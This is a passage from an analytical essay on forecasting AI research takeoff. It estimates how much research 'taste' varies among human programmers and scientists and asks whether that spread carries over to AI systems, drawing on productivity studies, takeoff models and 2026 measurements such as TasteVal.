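This is the formula for the output of the top 1% of researchers, with r added because the researcher can't see the values directly. For the best-liked tenth, 1.28 replaces 2.33. The table gives the taste multiplier of someone with 70% accuracy relative to someone with 60%:

| Spread in the value of ideas (σ) | If the laboratory tests a tenth of its ideas | If it tests a hundredth |
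|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

So the same difference in accuracy can be worth 20% or almost 200%. For comparison, citations to papers within a field have a σ of about 1.1.

The same calculation can also give the accuracy needed for a given taste ratio. Suppose the median researcher picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time and the laboratory tests one in a hundred of its ideas. For the best researcher to have 3.7 times the median's taste, as in the AI Futures Model, their accuracy would have to be 88% if σ is 1, or 73% if σ is 2. An accuracy of 88% on random pairs looks very high, because the safety researchers' 77% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 87% if they were all equally accurate, and their pairs were chosen for being clear-cut. An accuracy of 73% is easier to believe, so the AI Futures Model's ratio is more plausible if ideas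 differ greatly in value.

### The 28-to-1 programmer

Execution is easier to test, because a program either works or doesn't. The most famous result comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966; published in a computing journal in 1968). Sackman and his colleagues tested whether programmers work faster at a terminal connected directly to the computer than when they hand in their programs and wait two hours for the output. Twelve professionals with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze. They debugged one program by each method.

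Programmers were faster when they worked directly with the computer, but Sackman and colleagues were more struck by the differences between people. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6. People have quoted this 28 to 1 ratio ever since as proof that some programmers are vastly better than others.

Much of the gap came from the programmers' tools rather than their ability. Dickey pointed out in *Programmer Variability* (1981) that the slowest person had worked in machine language and waited two hours for each result, while the fastest had used a higher-level language and a direct connection to the computer. Dickey attributed a ratio of only about 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (1999), Prechelt found a maximum ratio of 14 to 1 among people who used the same method, or 9.5 to 1 excluding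 those who had written in machine language.

Prechelt's plots of the individual times show that the extreme ratios usually came from one very slow person, so the fastest may have been only slightly ahead of the median. Taking the square root of 14, as with Shockley's laboratory staff, would give a best-to-median ratio of 3.7, which may therefore be too high.

### Better data on programmers

Prechelt collected working times for 61 tasks from other experiments with a total of 614 participants, mostly students. He compared the median of the slowest quarter with the median of the fastest quarter, since one extreme person has little effect on either. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long. He also cites Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister's 1984 field study of 166 professionals at 35 organisations, in which the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half.

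These times still include luck, because a programmer may happen to see the solution at once or spend an afternoon on a silly mistake. Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, separated luck from lasting differences by comparing several tasks done by the same people. More than a third of the variation was within individuals. The remaining variation, between individuals, gives a variance in log productivity of 0.13 among 20 experienced Norwegian professionals and 0.22 among 494 people on an American training course.

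These studies report enough to estimate a top-to-median ratio, if productivity is lognormal. The ratios are new calculations:

| Group | Published spread | Ratio at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prechelt's 61 tasks | Slowest quarter takes 2 to 3 times as long as fastest | 2.5 to 4.4 |
| DeMarco and Lister's professionals | Slower half takes 1.9 times as long as faster half | 4.3 |
| Jørgensen's experienced professionals | Lasting variance of 0.13 | 3.0 |
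| Jørgensen's course participants | Lasting variance of 0.22 | 4.3 |

The figures in the first two rows include variation due to luck, and DeMarco and Lister's professionals also worked in very different offices. The lognormal assumption has some support. A lognormal distribution fitted best for 10 of the 21 tasks that Jørgensen examined, and a power law that falls off faster at the extreme fitted best for another 10. A pure power law fitted best for only one task, which had 15 usable results.

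When everyone has the same task, the best of 1,000 programmers is probably three or four times as productive as the median. That is close to the ratio of 4.1 for the physicists' citations per paper once luck is removed. But the programmers' ratio is for execution, and taste may vary by a different amount. Their ratio is also larger than the factor of about 1.9 that Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey implies for everything except taste, perhaps because AI companies hire so selectively that their engineers differ less than other programmers do.

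Measuring time can also hide the largest differences. On one of Jørgensen's tasks, only 15 of 100 professionals produced an acceptable solution. Among those 15, someone at the 90th percentile was 1.26 times as fast as someone at the 10th, the smallest gap in the study. That ratio excludes the other 85, even though solving a problem at all matters more than solving it quickly, and research consists largely of problems that most people would fail to solve.

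### Harder jobs and a day of research

The spread in output generally grows with the difficulty of the work. *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) combined many studies of workers' output and estimated that the standard deviation is about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex. In the most complex jobs, the best of 1,000 workers would produce 4.1 times as much as the median if output is lognormal, but only 2.5 times as much if it is normally distributed. The studies mostly describe typical workers, so they can't settle which distribution is right for the top 1 in 1,000.

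RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks from METR, is much closer to the work of an AI company. Wijk and colleagues (2024) gave human experts eight hours and the same computing resources for tasks such as speeding up code for graphics processors or using small experiments to predict how best to train a larger model. The experts had to choose what to try as well as make it work. Of 71 attempts by 61 people, 82% made some progress and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution.

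Experts evidently differ in what they achieve in a day with the same resources, but these results don't give a top-to-median ratio of productivity. The scores run from 0 for the code that everyone starts with to 1 for the reference solution, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean twice as much research as 0.4. The 61 experts made 71 attempts, so at most 10 of them tried more than once, and a low score could be due to poor judgement, an unfamiliar task or a bad day.

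### Luck in short tests and choices that compound

A single test can exaggerate how much faster the best person is. Given the variance from luck and lasting differences among Jørgensen's course participants, the fastest of 494 people on one task would typically be about 6 times as fast as the median. On other tasks, the same person would be only about 3 times as fast, because whoever comes first has usually been lucky as well as good. The ratio between the slowest and the fastest also grows with group size. With the same lasting differences and no luck, it would typically be about 3 among 6 people, 11 among 100 and 21 among 1,000.

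A short task can also make differences between researchers look too small. Suppose a researcher makes one important choice a month, and the benefits of these choices multiply. A researcher whose choices are each 10% better will have made 3.1 times as much progress after a year (1.1^12), but a test of one choice would show an advantage of only 10%. If the choices are independent and their benefits add up instead, the advantage stays at 10% however long the project lasts.

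Evidence from programming is mixed. Jørgensen describes a company where almost 200 programmers worked on the same software over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and the top programmer completed 8.3%, about 17 times the average. Output was far more unequal than in any of the timed tests, but some of the programmers worked on the software only part of the time. Jørgensen also found that, as developers gained experience, the gap between the more and less productive ones stayed about the same.

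A test that avoided both problems would need projects long enough for early choices to affect later ones, and several projects per person so that luck averaged out. If 50 researchers each did five month-long projects, the test would take about 21 years of combined working time and the compute for 250 projects. Even then, the best of 50 researchers would be well short of the best of 1,000.

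## Whether the human spread carries over to AI researchers

Forecasters who use human evidence to set a taste multiplier for AI have to assume that differences among scientists in general also exist inside one AI company, whose staff have all passed the same selection. They also have to assume that whatever separates the best researcher from the median would separate a superhuman AI from the best researcher.

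### From a whole field to one company

Selective hiring narrows the spread of taste, so the ratio between the best and median researchers can be 3 or 4 inside a company and much larger across the field. In the AI Futures Model, the ratio between the best of 1,000 employees and the median employee is 3.7. The table shows what spread across the field would produce that ratio, assuming that taste in the field is lognormal and that the company is equally likely to hire anyone above a cutoff.

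| Company hires from | σ across the field | Median employee relative to the field's median | Best of 1,000 people in the field relative to its median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 | 1 | 3.7 |
| The top half | 0.50 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| The top tenth | 0.63 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| The top hundredth | 0.77 | 7.4 | 11 |

If the company hires from the top tenth, the best of its 1,000 employees is 2.07 standard deviations above its median employee, compared with 3.09 in an unselected group. Each standard deviation therefore has to correspond to a larger difference in taste to produce the same gap between the best and median employees. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a frontier company's median researcher has 3 to 10 times the taste of the worldwide median, which would fit a company that hires from somewhere between the top tenth and the top 0.5%.

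Ratios measured in broader populations shrink by the same logic. The ratio of 9.9 for citations per paper across a whole discipline falls to 4.7 inside a company that hires from the top tenth, or 3.5 if it hires from the top hundredth. The ratio of 13 for papers by Norwegian scientists falls to 5.7 or 4.1, respectively. Only the 5.7 is above 5.3, the turning point for a taste-only singularity in the December model.

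But a company can't observe taste directly and has to judge it from publications, references and interviews. Suppose the field has a σ of 0.5, so the best of 1,000 people has 4.7 times the median taste. If the company hired exactly the tenth of the field with the most taste, the same ratio among its employees would be 2.8. If it instead hired the top tenth by a score that correlates at only 0.5 with the logarithm of taste, the ratio would be about 4.0. Its median employee would then have only 1.5 times the field's median taste, well short of Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess. So either companies recognise taste fairly well and the spread in the field is much larger than the spread inside them, or they recognise it badly and their staff are less exceptional than Kokotajlo and Lifland think.

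The distinction matters for the takeoff models because the AI Futures Model combines a human spread (a σ of 0.42) with a speed (1.35 standard deviations for every tenfold rise in effective compute). The two don't match if the speed describes progress through a whole profession and the spread describes one company's staff. With the field's σ of 0.63 from the third row, a tenfold rise in effective compute would multiply taste by 2.3 instead of 1.8. That would lower b from 1.2 to 0.90, which is enough to change the median forecast from slowing progress to acceleration.

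### Many copies of one excellent researcher

After automation, a company would run thousands of copies of one or a few AIs instead of employing 1,000 different excellent researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that the copies' shared blind spots would multiply progress by between 0.28 and 0.95. Their other factors for the superhuman AI researcher multiply to about 53, so its overall multiplier ranges from 15 to 50 depending on this guess alone. They use a smaller penalty for the superhuman coder, 0.8 to 1, because human colleagues could still help when the copies all get stuck in the same place.

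Many copies of a good reviewer can catch fewer flaws than two different average reviewers. Suppose a good reviewer overlooks 10% of the flaws in experiment designs and an average one overlooks 20%. If two average reviewers miss flaws independently of each other, only 4% get past both, but a thousand identical copies of the good reviewer still overlook 10%. Real copies would fall somewhere between identical and independent, because they can start from different instructions and their answers vary at random.

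Copies can also waste effort by finding the same ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them, slowly, while an AI picks fast but only up to a certain height. If λ is the share of apples within the AI's reach, r its picking speed and x the effort spent, then an AI working alone finds

share of improvements found = λ × (1 − e^(−r × x))

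The table applies this to two AIs, each of which finds half of the remaining apples within its reach on every run.

| Number of runs | AI that can reach 40% | AI that can reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 39% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 40% | 60% |

Two runs of the better AI find more than any number of runs of the weaker one. This is a strong argument for quality over quantity, but it also undermines the idea of a single taste multiplier, because the ratio between the two AIs changes as a problem is worked on. On a fresh problem, one run of the better AI finds 1.5 times as much as one run of the weaker AI. Once the weaker AI has found everything it can, only the better AI finds anything more, so the ratio is infinite. Human ratios may depend on the state of the field in the same way, with the best researchers furthest ahead on problems that many competent people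 have already worked on.

Cunningham and Shetty estimated in early 2026 that AI agents could improve well-studied AI algorithms by as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but that running an agent twice would not double the gain. In their model, each new generation of AI therefore brings a one-time jump, after which progress depends on humans again until a more capable AI arrives. For AI to keep improving itself without humans in this model, there must be enough improvements just beyond its current ability that each round of finding them raises that ability by more than the last round did. They think the AI Futures Model can't produce these jumps because it describes the state of AI software with a single number and doesn't distinguish shallow improvements from deep ones.

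Epoch AI points out that the apple-picking model assumes researchers search independently, while real researchers can coordinate. Copies of an AI could coordinate especially well by sharing a record of everything they have tried. Cunningham and Shetty accept that people can direct their search and aren't sure how much difference this would make. In the table, perfect coordination would let the weaker AI reach its 40% limit sooner, but not exceed it.

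Some evidence suggests that AI output is less diverse than human output. In a study reported in *Doom Researching* (2026), Moon and colleagues found that each additional AI-written essay added fewer new ideas to a collection than each additional human-written one, and that the gap widened as the collection grew. But essays differ greatly from experiments, and human researchers also converge on the same topics. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds that AI breakthroughs depend on researchers paying attention to diverse topics. Each breakthrough from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to large language models opened up new ideas but also drew researchers to the same topics, and the field then exhausted the new ideas faster than before. A fair estimate of what AI copies lose by thinking alike would compare them with researchers who converge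 in this way rather than with people who think independently.

### Room above the best human

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI research taste to improve well beyond the best human's because the human distribution shows no sign of levelling off at the top. If the best researchers were close to a limit, their taste should cluster just below it, as good students' scores do on an easy exam.

To judge how much room is left above today's best researchers, they use an analogy with Lindy's law, the informal rule that the longer something has already lasted, the longer it will probably last. A pile of leaves that has been on a lawn for several days may well stay a few more, while the Great Pyramid will probably stand for millennia more. They suggest that the best achievable human researcher might similarly be as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary peers, though they call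 this highly speculative.

How much room the analogy leaves above the best human researcher depends heavily on who counts as an ordinary peer. By their survey, the best researcher has 3.25 times the taste of the median colleague, which would leave room for another factor of 3.25. The best has 10 to 33 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, which would leave room for another factor of 10 to 33. If the peer is an average person, who can't do AI research at all, the analogy gives no finite answer. Lindy's law is also most convincing when we observe something at an unremarkable moment in its life, and it isn't obvious why the best living human should be at an unremarkable point on the scale of possible minds.

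They also guess that the best researcher on 1,000 Earths would have about 10 times the taste of the best on this one. If the best living researcher is one in a million, the best on 1,000 Earths is one in a billion, which is 6.0 standard deviations above the median instead of 4.75. A lognormal with a σ of 0.5 then gives an improvement of only 1.9 times, and a power law that matches it at the 99th percentile gives 7.8 times. A lognormal would need a σ of about 1.85 to give 10 times, but the best of 1,000 researchers would then have 300 times the median's taste, which nobody at an AI company reported.

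An AI can differ from people in size, architecture and learning algorithm. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at choosing experiments. They compare their position to that of a caveman wading into the sea, who can tell that the water gets deeper but not how deep it is miles from the shore.

However intelligent the AI is, it can't gain much by choosing well if the best experiments aren't much more valuable than ordinary ones. Suppose the values of ideas are lognormally distributed, and the median researcher picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time. The table shows how much more progress per experiment a researcher who knew exactly what every idea was worth would make than the median researcher.

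| Share of ideas the company can test | σ of idea values = 1 | σ of idea values = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.2x | 8.5x |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10x | 44x |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20x | 166x |

In the top right cell, perfect foresight would beat the AI Futures Model's best of 1,000 human researchers by a factor of only 2.3. Real AI would fall short of perfect foresight, and Cunningham (2025) notes in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that better thinking doesn't help at all where the results of experiments are entirely random. To reach 1,000x, an AI would have to choose from vastly more ideas than people have, come up with much better ones, or learn the same things from much cheaper experiments. None of these is impossible, but humans may vary more or less in these abilities than they do in judgement.

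Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written before AI could do much research, describes the same uncertainty and treats AI advantages of 3x and 1,000x as equally worth preparing for. The advantage would be 3x if progress comes from a steady series of small successes, each requiring routine work before the next is possible, and 1,000x if people routinely miss breakthroughs they could have spotted in data they already had.

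### Ranks and standard deviations

Kwa had no idea whether the AI Futures Model's superintelligent AI researcher, about nine standard deviations above the median, would find ideas 50 times better. Lifland replied that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range, but that the model caps taste, so taste grows more slowly than an exponential at that level. The height of the cap is also a guess. Human data can't determine it, since on a bell curve only one person in 100 billion billion would be that far above the median.

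Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives two models for extending the human scale. Greenblatt, who developed them, guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could allow three times as many copies of an AI, each 1.25 times as fast and of higher quality. In the rank-order model, the gain in quality improves the AI's rank 20-fold, so an AI level with the 200th best researcher in the world would become level with the 10th. Once the AI is the best, each further tenfold gain in rank is like choosing the best researcher from ten Earths. In the standard-deviation model, the gain in quality is 1.2 standard deviations.

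Greenblatt's median guess is that an AI company would achieve about six such tenfold increases in the year after it fully automates its research. In the rank-order model, an AI that started level with roughly the 10th best researcher would then match the best researcher from 10 million Earths. In the standard-deviation model, it would be 6.7 standard deviations above the best human. That is a much larger improvement. In a field of 2 million people, the best researcher from 10 million Earths would be only about 2.5 standard deviations above the best human, because each additional standard deviation is rarer than the last.

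Neither model estimates how much more progress such an AI would make. That depends on the distribution of taste, so the table converts both results into estimates of progress under two distributions, a lognormal and a power law, that agree at the 99th percentile.

| How AI improves | Advantage over the best human if taste is lognormal (σ = 0.5) | Advantage if taste follows a power law |
|---|---|---|
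| By rank | 3.6x | 120x |
| By standard deviations | 29x | 17 million x |

The bottom right figure is absurd, which suggests that steady gains in standard deviations can't continue for long if taste follows a power law. The other three figures still differ by a factor of more than 30, and even perfect knowledge of the taste of every researcher up to the top 1% would give very little basis for choosing among them.

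Greenblatt thinks ranks may be a better measure of progress around the top of the human range, which AI has usually taken a while to cross, and standard deviations a better measure beyond it. The best Go program anyone could train today might have between a thousand and 100 million times as much effective compute as the first program to beat the best human. If each tenfold increase in effective compute improved its rank 20-fold, the program should be about as good as the best player from between 10,000 and 30 billion Earths. Greenblatt expects that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a human who could beat it.

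Go is good evidence that AI can go far beyond the human range, but not that doing so is worth much in research. A Go player only needs to be slightly better than the opponent to win consistently, and Go has no equivalent of getting 50 times as much from an experiment. Greenblatt accepts that returns could diminish sharply just above the human range even if they don't within it. The reason to expect otherwise is again that the best researchers at AI companies seem to be much better than the median at using compute.

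The figure of 1.2 standard deviations is uncertain too. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5 and scored about 1 standard deviation higher on exams with known human scores. The progress of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and a comparison of human brain size with IQ suggests 2 to 6. With the AI Futures Model's human spread, a rate of 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase gives a b of 1.6, which is a clear slowdown. A rate of 4 gives 0.67, an acceleration about as strong as in the April forecast.

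### Faster AI research in 2026

By late 2026, AI companies had begun to publish figures on the pace of their research and AI's share of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, includes an index of how far its AI, Claude, has automated the company's research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

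The index measures who does the work, not how much progress results. If every task used to take the same amount of staff time and the 26% now took none, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much work (1 / 0.74). This could happen even if Claude had no better taste than the median employee. One excellent decision about what to train next could matter more than thousands of coding tasks but would hardly affect the index.

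METR's *Notes* summarises a July 2026 argument by Kwa that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. Kwa bases this on standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. An outside observer could easily attribute a speedup that large to better research taste.

Pretraining loss measures results more directly. It is a model's error in predicting unseen text, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven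 times as fast.

Better taste would produce a steeper fall like this, but so would more training compute, more researchers or faster coding. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw proposes an explanation that doesn't require AI to have helped with the research. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, on computing power it had not been fully using. The kink in the curve coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the loss fell quickly in 2026 partly because it had fallen unusually slowly before.

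Pretraining loss also doesn't measure everything researchers achieve. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A researcher with excellent taste in reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

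Changes in measures that include this later stage also have too many possible causes. In a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist used Epoch AI's index of general capabilities to compare OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. People have credited coding agents with the later acceleration, but nobody credited them with the earlier one, because agents were not good enough then. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

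### AI taste compared with human taste

A test of taste alone has to hold coding and compute fixed, as TasteVal does. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and used the best expert attempt at each of eight problems as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

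This allows a rough placement of an AI on the human scale. Each problem had three experts on average. If they were typical of a company's staff and taste varies as in the AI Futures Model, the best of three would have about 1.4 times the median taste. Opus 5.5 would then have 3.2 times the median taste, roughly that of the best of 400 researchers. The confidence interval runs from the best of 8 to the best of 100,000. Luck in the experts' best attempts adds further uncertainty.

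The multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Four more doublings would take AI from 3.2 times the median to 51 times, the level of a superintelligent AI researcher. That would take a year at the recent rate and more than four and a half years at the earlier one. If the multiplier has a ceiling just above the human range, its growth should slow after models overtake the experts. It has not slowed so far, but only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts, and not by much.

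However, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Recent models have mainly become much faster at reaching scores that experts can also reach, which is useful when compute is scarce but is different from finding something no expert would have found. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so this reflects the limits of 40-hour projects on a single processor more than a lack of originality in AI.

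The models also don't behave like human experts who are a few standard deviations better. The strongest humans first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated an experiment, and the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. However, more thinking may improve an AI's taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated factor of 1.38 and it cost 53% more to run, though chance could explain the gain. The scoring method is usually hidden in real research, and when they hid it on four problems, the model's multiplier fell by about half.

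Jaffe and Sherburn then put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Measuring the rate directly replaces both the human spread and the guess about how quickly AI moves through it, but it still requires assuming that AI's choice of problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, is improving as quickly as its choice of experiments.
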